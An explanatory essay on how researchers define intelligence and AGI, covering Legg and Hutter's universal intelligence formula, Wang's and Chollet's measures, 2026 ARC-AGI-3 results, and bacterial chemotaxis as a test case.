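# Defining general intelligence in machines and living things, and why the proposed criteria disagree

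## What do people mean by intelligence, general intelligence and AGI?

Intelligence is, roughly, the ability to learn, solve problems and act successfully in varied circumstances. Psychologists have mostly used the word for differences between people. Biologists apply it to animals and, more recently, to plants and single cells, while computer scientists use it for an ability they want machines to have. These groups have never agreed on a definition. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with broad ability. Most definitions compare that ability with a human's but set different thresholds, so whether current claims that AGI has arrived are right depends partly on which definition is used.

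Many definitions of intelligence use the terms agent, environment and goal. An agent is anything that receives information from its surroundings and acts on them. The environment is everything outside the agent that it can sense or affect. A goal is an outcome that the agent keeps working towards when conditions change. A household thermostat is an agent under this broad definition because it registers the temperature of the room, which is its environment, and switches the boiler on or off. It is much less clear whether the thermostat has a goal of its own or only serves its owner's.

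The terms "agent" and "environment" fit some systems badly. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of AI programs that make images or videos, which often have no clear line between the two. One can treat the person typing the request as the program's environment, but then almost any software has an environment.

### Some seventy definitions

In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, the AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007) list 71 definitions, of which 18 come from dictionaries, encyclopedias and other collective sources, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Some explain very little. The psychologist E. Boring defined intelligence as whatever intelligence tests measure, and H. Woodrow called it "the capacity to acquire capacity". Others make intelligence depend on the setting. A. Anastasi tied it to survival and advancement within a particular culture,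 which implies that the same person could be more intelligent in one society than in another.

Different groups emphasize different things in their definitions. Twelve of the 18 collective definitions mention learning, but only two of the AI researchers' definitions do. Nine of the AI researchers' definitions use the word "goal", compared with two of the psychologists' 35 and none of the collective ones.

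Legg and Hutter nevertheless found three recurring themes. Intelligence belongs to an individual agent interacting with an environment, it relates to success at some objective, and it depends on how well the agent adjusts to different objectives and environments. From these they built a definition, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They left out learning and understanding because, they argue, an agent needs both to succeed in so many environments. The collected definitions do contain the three themes, but the AI researchers' entries fit them better than the dictionaries' do, and a reader who started from the dictionaries might have put learning first.

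Legg and Hutter concede that no definition is objectively the correct one. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) borrows criteria for choosing between definitions from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Carnap held that an exact replacement for a loose everyday word can be more or less satisfactory, but not right or wrong. The replacement should be close to ordinary use, exact, helpful to scientists in formulating general laws, and simple. It can depart somewhat from ordinary use, as when zoologists gained by excluding whales from "fish", a word that once included them. But it must keep some connection to ordinary use, so defining intelligence as speed over 100 metres would fail even though speed can be measured precisely.

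Carnap concluded that scholars arguing about probability had been discussing two separate ideas. One was how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, and the other was how often something happens in the long run. He thought no broader concept covered both. Intelligence could also be several separate ideas with no broader concept that covers them. Chen thinks one definition is enough, and defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future combined with the ability to benefit from the predictions.

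### What "general" adds, and where AGI came from

*General intelligence*, a reference article on a forum about AI, uses "general" to mean the range of different subjects that a mind can learn without inborn preparation for each. In its example, bees build hives and beavers build dams, largely by instinct, while a person can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure inside it. Great skill at one thing is no evidence of such range. Chess seemed a good test of intelligence until machines played it well, largely by brute-force search through possible moves, as Legg and Hutter observe in *Universal Intelligence* (2007).

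Psychologists use the word in an older and different sense. Wolfram, in *A New Kind of Science*, traces it to Charles Spearman, who suggested in 1904 that a general factor, now usually written *g*, lies behind performance on all intellectual tasks. This statistical factor accounts for the tendency of people who score well on one mental test to score well on others. It describes differences between people and doesn't measure how many kinds of task any one person can learn.

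The AI researcher Goertzel writes in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than others, and he distinguishes how general a system's intelligence is from how much intelligence it has. Melanie Mitchell, who studies cognition in AI at the Santa Fe Institute, told Science Friday that she dislikes the term AGI, partly because it rests on the assumption that humans have something like general intelligence.

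The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a paper about arms races. Gubrud worried that self-replicating factories and advanced AI would make military confrontations unstable. He wanted a name for machines that could replace people in running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle. Such machines would match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and be usable for almost any industrial or military task that would otherwise need a human mind. He said they need not be conscious or resemble the brain.

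The term spread from another source. Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book with the provisional title "Real AI". Goertzel thought the title too controversial and asked friends for a better one. Shane Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence", and Goertzel liked its echo of *g*. He avoided "strong AI" because philosophers already used it for a claim about machines having minds. Goertzel dates Legg's suggestion to "2002 or so". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, dates it to 2001 and adds that Legg did not know of Gubrud's paper.

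As Burnell and colleagues report it, the book's definition requires an AGI to have a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, solve varied complex problems in varied contexts, and learn to solve problems it did not know about when its makers built it. Unlike Gubrud's definition, it does not mention humans. A machine that could replace any factory manager or pilot but had no understanding of itself would meet Gubrud's definition but not the book's. A slow, self-aware learner well below human level could meet the book's definition but not Gubrud's.

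In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, Mitchell recalls that common definitions of AGI later dropped physical tasks, once it became obvious that robots would keep struggling with laundry and doorknobs. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then the ability to do whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. In its charter, OpenAI uses the term for "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

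### One measure or a list of criteria

Some definitions treat intelligence as a single quantity that a system can have more or less of. Most of the six that Chen reviews are of this kind, including IQ scores, success at gaining reward, efficiency of learning and accuracy of prediction. A single measure makes any two systems comparable, at least in principle, and it need not exclude anything, since a bacterium may score very low. But such a definition can include too much. Wolfram notes that even a fluid flowing around an obstacle can pass for a system adapting to its circumstances, and he guesses that any workable definition will have to rely on specific details of human intelligence.

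Other definitions list several features. In *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025), Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues drew ten criteria from Legg and Hutter's collection and other literature. Between November 2024 and January 2025, they asked 303 researchers, many in language processing, machine learning and neuroscience, which criteria were relevant to their own use of the word "intelligence".

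| Criterion | Meaning given to respondents, in brief | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | Handling new types of data and situations | 86% |
| Adaptability | Making sense of new environments or tasks | 83% |
| Reasoning | Logical inference | 83% |
| Knowledge acquisition | Gaining knowledge and skills | 79% |
| Problem solving | Solving specific problems in a familiar area | 74% |
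| Planning | Anticipating events and organising actions | 70% |
| Perception | Extracting useful information and acting on it | 63% |
| Goal achievement | Accomplishing defined objectives | 55% |
| Environment interaction | Being part of a physical or virtual environment | 45% |
| Embodiment | Having a physical situation | 23% |

Goals, which are central to Legg and Hutter's definition, ranked eighth. Another 86 people started the survey but didn't finish it, many leaving just after the questions about their background. Højer and colleagues suspect that even researchers interested in intelligence find it hard to say what they mean by it.

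How a list of criteria can be used depends on whether the criteria are constitutive or indicators. A constitutive criterion is part of what the thing is. Being unmarried is part of being a bachelor, so being married is enough to rule someone out. An indicator is evidence that usually goes with the thing. Doctors take fever seriously as a sign of infection, but people can have an infection without a fever, or a fever from heatstroke.

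The first axiom of *What is Meant by AGI?* (2024) is that anything intelligent can learn. This makes the ability to learn part of what intelligence is, whereas Legg and Hutter treat learning as a means to success. A chess program that never changes from one game to the next has no intelligence under the axiom, but it has a little under Legg and Hutter's definition because it reaches its goal in one narrow environment.

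One example of an indicator is a test described in astrobiology lecture notes from the University of Maryland. The experimenter puts food behind a see-through fence, with the end of the fence in view. Pigs walk around it, while cows stand and look at the food. Walking around the fence is evidence of some problem-solving ability, but nobody would include it in a definition of intelligence.

Confusion starts when people treat an indicator of intelligence as its definition. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) note in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* that some researchers who search for life on other planets define intelligence as building radio telescopes. This is a sensible guide to what astronomers could detect, but taken literally it would mean that no human was intelligent before the twentieth century. The survey by Højer and colleagues doesn't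 make clear which it means, because "relevant" could describe either an indicator or a definition.

### Five criteria from different fields

Five criteria recur in arguments about both organisms and machines: recognising the environment, having goals, acquiring energy, cooperating, and using tools. No published definition or list seems to require all five. The criteria come from separate fields with different purposes.

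The idea that intelligence includes recognition comes from the psychology of perception. F. N. Freeman's entry in the 2007 collection includes the "capacity for perceptual recognition", and Burnell and colleagues make perception one of the ten faculties in their account of general intelligence. The emphasis on goals comes mainly from AI research, though some biologists now also treat them as central. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) describes intelligence in organisms and machines as a capacity to pursue goals in many conditions.

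Energy acquisition appears in work that starts from survival and physics, but not in the 2007 collection, the survey's ten criteria, or Burnell and colleagues' ten faculties. *Computational Concept of the Psyche* (2026) calls a continuous supply of energy the foundation of survival. By contrast, *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) treats energy as a limit on any intelligent system, and a system can stay within that limit without acquiring its own energy.

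Cooperation is a topic in the study of animal societies and collective behaviour. The closest item in Burnell and colleagues' list is social cognition, the ability to interpret social information and respond suitably, but deceiving people requires this as much as working with them does. Tool use has a longer history as a test for animals. According to Wolfram, investigators from the late 1800s onwards looked for it alongside planning, language, logic and arithmetic. By the mid-1900s they had become more cautious, because an unnoticed cue could often explain behaviour that looked like thought.

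Two works come close to combining all five. In *A Theory of Intelligences*, Hochberg (2023) defines an agent as something that uses outside energy to reduce disorder, and he centres his theory on solving and planning goals. He calls technology, society and collectives "proxies", meaning supports that were not part of the system at its start. They extend what an agent can do, and he thinks a general theory needs them, but he does not require every intelligent thing to use tools or cooperate. *Intelligence is adaptive control of energy through information*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, includes information, energy and goals in its definition, but covers tools and social coordination only in the discussion. Anyone who wants to make all five conditions of intelligence therefore has to argue for the combination, since it is not already in the literature.

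### Eight cases

Definitions of intelligence are easiest to compare when applied to the same cases. A bacterium swims towards food without a nervous system. A plant bends towards light, closes its pores when short of water and shifts growth between root and shoot. Both are studied in basal cognition, the field concerned with sensing, memory and decision-making in cells and in organisms without nervous systems. *Cognition all the way down 2.0* (Chis-Ciure and Levin, 2025) proposes measuring intelligence, even in organisms like these, by how efficiently a living system searches through the possibilities open to it.

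A digger wasp digs a burrow and stocks it with paralysed prey for its young. The sequence looks planned, but judging the wasp's intelligence depends on how far it can depart from that sequence when something goes wrong. Some crow species, by contrast, make tools and solve unfamiliar problems. An ant colony moves workers from one job to another although no ant directs the whole, so definitions of intelligence that refer to an individual agent are hard to apply to it.

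Nearly everyone accepts that adult humans are intelligent. Højer and colleagues also asked their respondents which of several organisms and machines were intelligent, and almost all chose humans. Cats and ants both got more votes than any artificial system, and chatbots built on large language models (programs trained on huge amounts of text) came between ants and amoebas. Those AI systems are now about two years old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. Many respondents probably did not treat their criteria as strict requirements, since over four-fifths had picked reasoning as a criterion and ants are not known for logical inference.

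A chess engine can beat every human player but can do nothing else. A current AI agent is a language model inside a harness, the software that supplies it with memory, tools and instructions. It can write programs, search the internet and carry out long tasks. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the model and harness together, because the model alone behaves differently from the system people use. They admit it is awkward that the intelligence credited to the same model then changes with the harness, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator.

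## Can one measure rate every kind of agent?

Legg and Hutter wanted one scale for people, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots. In *Universal Intelligence* they turned their definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula that in principle gives any agent a score. The AI researchers Pei Wang and François Chollet have proposed narrower measures. Wang's measure ranks only systems that are already comparable, and Chollet's covers only tasks that matter to people.

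### Universal intelligence

The formula assumes that the agent and environment take turns. On each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game in which someone keeps tossing two 50-cent coins and the player guesses how many will come up heads. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, and the coins on the table are the observation. A player who guesses right keeps the coins as a reward. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is always to guess one head, but an intelligent player would notice if they were biased and change the guess.

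They chose rewards because nobody can explain a goal in words to a dog, or to most machines. A trainer can still teach the dog a great many tricks by feeding it at the right moments. An agent that chases rewards may or may not have goals of its own, but the formula needs only the rewards. The agent's score is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence. π represents the agent only by how likely it is to take each action after each possible history, so its inner workings don't affect Υ. E contains every environment whose behaviour a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.

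K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself. The environment's weight in the sum is 2^(−K(μ)), which halves with every extra bit, so simple environments count most. Legg and Hutter base this on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An intelligent person asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, although a longer formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

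An example with only two environments shows how the sum works. The first has complexity 2 and the second has complexity 5, so their weights are 1/4 and 1/32. Agent A collects the full reward in the first and nothing in the second. Agent B collects half the reward in the first and all of it in the second.

| Agent | Reward in first environment | Reward in second environment | Score with complexities 2 and 5 | Score with complexities 5 and 2 |
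|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.27 |

Agent A leads agent B by 0.25 to about 0.16. But a program's length depends on the computer that runs it, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. A machine with a built-in command for chess could describe chess in a few bits, while one without it would need pages of rules. If a different reference machine swaps the two complexities, B leads by about 0.27 to 0.03, although neither agent has changed.

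An agent that acts at random scores low over the full set of environments. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, also scores low, because chess is fairly complex and so carries little weight in the sum. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have paid off scores higher than Deep Blue. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Hutter, gets the maximum score. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Legg and Hutter do not know how high a human would score. Much of the brain is specialised for information from human senses, and they suspect that people may not score very high compared with some learning algorithms.

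Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Hutter accept this and compare intelligence with randomness. A random sequence contains no pattern, but a statistician can only check for some patterns. Defining randomness as passing those checks would be a mistake, because someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating universal intelligence by generating programs at random and testing the agent with each one as its environment. The comparison with randomness is a fair defence of their definition if there is a definite value to estimate, but the value depends on the reference machine.

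### How much the reference machine matters

For measuring complexity alone, the choice of machine makes little difference. Any general-purpose machine can simulate any other using a fixed translation program, so changing the machine alters every length by at most a fixed number of bits. In his doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Jan Leike notes that for prediction, too, the change adds at most a constant to the number of errors. In the formula for Υ, however, a difference of a few bits multiplies or divides an environment's weight, and three bits were enough to reverse the order of A and B.

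Legg and Hutter knew that changing the reference machine could change the order of agents, but they expected the effect to be small for capable agents and simple reference machines. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how large it can be. In one of their example environments, the first action brings either the full reward forever or none at all. They then pick a reference machine that gives this environment a weight of 0.999. Every agent that happens to make the right first move now scores above 0.999, and every other agent scores below 0.001, whatever else either can do. More generally, they prove that any behaviour a program can produce, including doing nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum with a suitable reference machine. AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. They conclude that the measure, which Hutter helped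 to invent, is "entirely subjective".

Leike and Hutter concede that such machines are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory account of what makes a machine natural. Markus Müller tried to derive one from how easily machines simulate each other, but the calculation turned out to have no solution. Hutter had earlier suggested allowing only machines with a short translation program to or from some standard machine, but choosing the standard machine raises the same problem. The restriction may also be too weak. Leike and Hutter describe a machine that needs only about ten extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs, yet makes AIXI follow an arbitrary policy for as long as that policy's expected reward is more than a thousandth of the maximum.

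Some choices of machine are still more sensible than others. Researchers could agree on one simple machine, much as they agreed on the length of a metre, and compare agents on it. The choice of machine, however, can affect which of two agents ranks as more intelligent, so a close result would partly reflect that choice. The metre does not have this problem, because its length never affects which of two tables is longer.

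Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, object that Legg and Hutter's definition takes the agent, its goals and its boundary with the environment as given, and so leaves out how they arise. The definition also fits badly when several agents form their goals while interacting with one another. Someone has to decide what counts as reward for an organism before the formula can score it. Legg and Hutter remark that if success were measured by survival or number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth.

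### Wang: adapting without enough knowledge or time

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Pei Wang defines intelligence as a system's capacity to adapt to its environment with "insufficient knowledge and resources". A system has sufficient knowledge when it already has a procedure that solves the problem perfectly, and sufficient resources when it has the time and memory to run that procedure. A program that sorts a list of names usually has both, so Wang does not count it as intelligent, however fast it is.

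He sets three conditions. The system must be finite, with roughly fixed speed and memory that it has to manage itself. It must work in real time, where new tasks can arrive at any moment and a late answer loses value. It must also be open, with no limits on what it may encounter or be asked to do, even if this contradicts its beliefs. Such a system can never be sure it has the best answer, because it must always leave some possibilities unexamined.

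Wang treats fixed ability as the opposite of intelligence, calling it instinct in animals and computation in computers. He thinks instinct is simpler and more efficient where conditions hardly change, and that neither instinct nor intelligence is any use where they change chaotically. He also judges adaptation by the attempt rather than the result, so a system that adjusts sensibly to its past experience has adapted even if the world then changes and the adjustment makes things worse.

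Crosby and Shevlin (2020) replied that success at tasks should count for somewhat more, because people take it into account when they call an animal or a human expert intelligent. They have a point, since someone who watched a crow fail every puzzle would not usually call it clever just because it kept revising its approach.

Wang's definition separates intelligent from unintelligent systems but does not provide a universal scale. In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, his online book, he says that of two otherwise equal systems, the more intelligent is the one that adapts faster, accepts more kinds of input, or uses its resources better. If a system has ten comparable rivals and is more intelligent than seven of them, its degree of intelligence is 7/10. He concedes that this method cannot compare two arbitrary systems, such as a crow and a chess engine.

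Wang's sharpest disagreement with Legg and Hutter is over whether the definition should include resource limits. They consider such limits either superfluous or wrong. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they argue, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person because its brain was smaller. Wang answers that every intelligence test he knows of has a time limit, stated or not, and that people do not admire a solver who checks every possibility and picks the best. AIXI does essentially that, with unlimited computing power. The rat example shows that people don't ordinarily call a system more intelligent for using less hardware, but it doesn't address Wang's concern about whether a system has to decide what to ignore.

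*What is Meant by AGI?* proposes a milder version in which resources need only be limited, not insufficient. Under this version, an ordinary machine learning system counts as intelligent during training, but not once training ends and it only applies what it has learned.

### Chollet: how efficiently a system learns

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, begins with the observation that developers can buy skill. With enough training data, or enough knowledge written in by hand, a program can become excellent at almost any one task and still be unable to learn another. He therefore measures skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how much new skill a system gains for a given amount of experience and built-in knowledge. Stripped of its details, his formula gives each task this contribution:

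value × skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

The system's intelligence is the average over a chosen set of tasks, and over the different courses that its training might take.

Priors are the part of a solution the system starts with. Chollet expresses them as a fraction of the shortest program that solves the task, so they run from 0 for no help to 1 for a complete answer. Knowledge unrelated to the task hardly counts. Experience is the relevant new information the system receives while learning, measured on the same scale. If a fast learner gets everything it needs from ten lessons, ninety more identical lessons add nothing to its experience. Skill is performance at a fixed standard, and value is the importance the tester attaches to that skill.

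Generalization difficulty is how far a good solution must depart from the simplest one that would have worked in training. Chollet gives an example with points on a line. A program learns that the point at −0.75 is "false" and the point at 0.15 is "true", and the simplest rule that fits is that only points above zero are true. The rule fails on a new point at −0.1, which is also true. A longer program that stored both examples and copied the label of the nearer one would have been right. Tasks with many such cases have high generalization difficulty.

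Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.6, and both start with priors of 0.1. The first needs experience of 0.2 and the second needs 0.5. Leaving out value and skill, which are equal, the first scores 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2) = 2 and the second scores 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.5) = 1, so the first is twice as intelligent on this task. A third system with the full solution built in has nothing left to generalize, so its generalization difficulty and its score are both 0.

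Chollet also distinguishes the learner from what it produces. The process that trains a network to play a game can be intelligent, but the finished network is only a "skill program", a fixed record of what the process achieved.

In "On the Measure of Intelligence", François Chollet rejects Legg and Hutter's universal scale, arguing that human intelligence is specialised. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but at finding the longest route they do worse than a crude rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. He therefore restricts his measure to tasks that matter to humans, and compares only systems that can learn the same tasks and start with similar knowledge. A bacterium cannot learn any of these tasks, so the measure cannot usefully rate one. The exact quantities also cannot be computed because, like Legg and Hutter's, they depend on Kolmogorov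 complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary on Chollet written as a dialogue, doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts efficient learning as one manifestation of it. Efficient learning would then be an indicator of intelligence, not its whole definition. Chollet could accept this, since he says his definition is meant to be useful, not the only true one.

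### ARC-AGI-3, a test of efficient learning

Chollet turned his definition into a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). The first version consisted of coloured-grid puzzles, each with about three worked examples from which the test-taker had to infer a rule. ARC Prize, the foundation he started with Mike Knoop, now believes that AI companies have trained their models on so many similar puzzles, deliberately or not, that the first two versions no longer measure only the ability to solve unfamiliar puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' colour code without being given it, which indicates that it had been trained on such puzzles.

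The third version consists of games, described in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. They assume only the kind of knowledge that Chollet takes to be inborn, such as that objects persist and that some things move with a purpose. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine what the player learned earlier. According to *Schema* (2026), 25 games are public, 55 are semi-private and used by the organisers for testing, and 55 are reserved for a competition.

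The score depends on action efficiency. For each level, the organisers divide the human number of actions by the system's number and square the result. A system that needs twice as many actions as people gets 25% of the credit, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, and one that needs four times as many gets about 6%. Later levels count for more, and no level can earn more than 115%. Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so thinking does not lower the score.

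ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from 458 members of the public. Participants came to a test centre in San Francisco and had one attempt at each game they played. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning at least two people beat each one. On the public games, however, participants finished only 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only 2 of the 14 people who tried another did. A score of 100% therefore represents the typical successful player on each level, and an ordinary participant would score well below it.

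AI systems went from almost nothing to the human baseline within 2026:

| Date in 2026 | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | All frontier systems tested | Below 1% |
| Spring | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Before 24 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |
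| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined the models' failures in the spring, using 160 recorded games. The models often saw what a key did but didn't work out what it was for. They mistook unfamiliar games for Tetris or Breakout, and sometimes cleared the first level with a wrong theory of the game, then failed the second because of it. The Decoder reported that the record score was 7.8% by summer, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) later reported a score of 30.2% for that model.

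*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize in September, describes how Astra devised a compact notation for the rules of each game and planned its moves in that notation. With the better harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games. The November scores in the table come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which also shows that the ability has spread unevenly. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, released in October, scores 94.5% on the first version of the test and 5.8% on the third.

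Astra's two September scores differ because of the harness. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter preserves its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. Which score to credit to Astra depends on whether the harness counts as part of the system. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should manage with the Standard harness. But a human player does not forget an unfinished train of thought after every move, so the higher score may be the fairer comparison.

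These results are strong evidence that the best current models can learn small, unfamiliar games from very few moves. They are weaker evidence about Chollet's full ratio, because the test counts experience within the game but does not measure priors, which the use of new games is meant to make irrelevant. In 2019 Chollet wrote that nobody should use such a test on AI systems with more extensive priors than the test assumes, and a model trained on a large share of the internet surely has them. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and notes that the games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and goals.

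### Bennett: a program has no intelligence on its own

In *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, Bennett (2025) argues that Legg and Hutter's measure and Chollet's both mistakenly treat intelligence as a property of software. He writes success as f3(f2(f1)), where f1 is the program, f2 is the hardware that runs it and produces behaviour, and f3 is the world, including whoever judges the outcome, which determines whether the behaviour succeeds. Changing f2 or f3 can turn success into failure while f1 stays the same. A walking program that works in one robot may topple another with longer legs, so it makes little sense to ask how good the program is in itself.

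Bennett calls the mistake "computational dualism", after Descartes, who thought the mind acted on the body through the pineal gland. Bennett argues that AI researchers have given the gland's role to a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. He cites Leike and Hutter's result as an example, because the reference machine stands between the program and the world and can make any program look good.

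Legg and Hutter have a partial answer. Their agent can be anything that receives observations and acts, so a tester can treat a whole crow, body included, as the agent. This accounts for the crow's legs, but the reference machine still sets the weights. For Chollet's measure, Astra's scores illustrate Bennett's point. The result rose from 62.7% to 99.9% when the software around the model changed and the model stayed the same.

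Bennett's definition builds on Wang's and rates program, hardware and environment together. One system is more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can, and more. This avoids giving tasks arbitrary weights, but it leaves many pairs of systems unranked. A crow can find food and a chess engine can win at chess, but neither can do the other's task, so neither is more adaptable.

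### Where the three measures disagree

Leike and Hutter prove that a program can score arbitrarily close to AIXI by storing AIXI's moves for a long enough initial period in a lookup table. Legg and Hutter's measure rates this program as almost perfectly intelligent, and Legg and Hutter say explicitly that they do not care what goes on inside an agent. Chollet's measure gives it a score of about zero because all the answers were there at the start. Wang would not count it as intelligent because it has sufficient knowledge and never needs to adapt. Nobody could build so large a table, but the measures also disagree about other systems.

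| System | Legg and Hutter | Wang | Chollet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table of AIXI's moves | Near the maximum | Not intelligent | About zero |
| Chess engine that never changes | Very low | Not intelligent | About zero |
| Digger wasp repeating a fixed sequence | Low | Instinct, not intelligence | Outside the range of tasks |
| Adult human | Unknown, perhaps modest | Intelligent | The standard of comparison |
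| Network frozen after training on one game | Low | Not intelligent | A product of intelligence |
| GPT-6 Astra learning a new game | Probably high | Unclear | Above the human baseline, if ARC-AGI-3 is a fair proxy |

The last two rows differ even though Astra's network is presumably also frozen while it plays. Astra starts a game without knowing the rules, finds them by experiment and changes its behaviour, using its notes and stored reasoning. Chollet's scheme treats a system that is still adapting as still in its learning phase, so the model, notes and harness together can count as an intelligent system.

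Wang's conditions are harder to check. Astra has finite memory and has to decide what to keep, which fits his first condition. But an ARC-AGI-3 game does not change until the player moves, and the player can think indefinitely without lowering its score. To test whether Astra is intelligent in Wang's sense, a tester would have to interrupt it with unrelated tasks and make its answers worth less the longer it thinks.

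## Is recognising the environment enough for intelligence?

Any agent has to take in information about its environment before it can respond, and some people call that ability intelligence. Taiz, Alkon and colleagues (2019), in *Plants Neither Possess nor Require Consciousness*, suggest using "intelligence" broadly to mean the ability to receive and process information from the environment. They accept that this makes every organism intelligent, and that one could even speak of intelligent chloroplasts, the parts of a plant cell that capture light.

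Recognising the environment can mean at least three things. An agent may simply respond to a signal, as a thermostat does. It may compare signals over time, so that it responds to changes as well as levels. Or it may sort situations into kinds, so that it can treat two different-looking things alike because both are food, and deal with examples it has never met. Much of the argument about bacteria, plants and AI comes from using the word "recognising" for all three.

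### How a bacterium finds food

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* can find its way towards food, a behaviour that biologists call chemotaxis. Even in an organism this simple, it is hard to say where mere reaction stops and intelligence begins.

When the filaments all turn anticlockwise, they form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a fairly straight line for about a second, which is called a run. When some of them reverse, the bundle separates and the cell tumbles for about a tenth of a second, which leaves it pointing in a more or less random direction. Then it runs again. The cell cannot steer towards food, but it tumbles less often while the concentration of a food chemical is rising. Runs towards the food therefore last longer, and the cell gradually drifts in that direction.

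To do this the cell needs some trace of the concentration a moment earlier. Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland showed in 1972 that bacteria have one. They suddenly mixed swimming *Salmonella* into a liquid that contained an evenly spread, higher concentration of an attractive chemical. The cells stopped tumbling for a while, as if they were heading towards food, and then went back to normal. The cells were reacting to the difference between the new liquid and the old one.

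The memory is chemical. Receptor proteins on the cell control an enzyme whose activity makes the filaments reverse. When a food molecule binds to a receptor, the enzyme becomes less active and the run continues. Meanwhile, a slower reaction attaches methyl groups to the receptors, which brings the enzyme's activity back up. If the food concentration falls, another enzyme removes methyl groups. The number of methyl groups lags a few seconds behind the concentration, so it records the recent past, and the cell's tumbling depends on the difference between that record and the current concentration.

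A simple thermostat keeps no record of past temperatures. At 18 degrees it turns the heating on, whether the room was warmer or colder a minute ago. But an engineer could easily make it store the last reading, and many modern heating controllers do track how fast a room is warming. Anyone who calls a bacterium intelligent because it compares signals over time must call those controllers intelligent too, or point to some other difference.

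One possible difference is that the bacterium is alive. *De-anthropomorphizing the mind* (Dodig-Crnkovic, 2026) defines cognition as acquiring, transforming, storing and using information to regulate behaviour, and finds it in all organisms. Some materials also store information and react differently because of it, but the paper calls this only a forerunner of cognition because the materials do not maintain themselves. The heating controller does not maintain itself either, so it is ruled out regardless of what it recognises.

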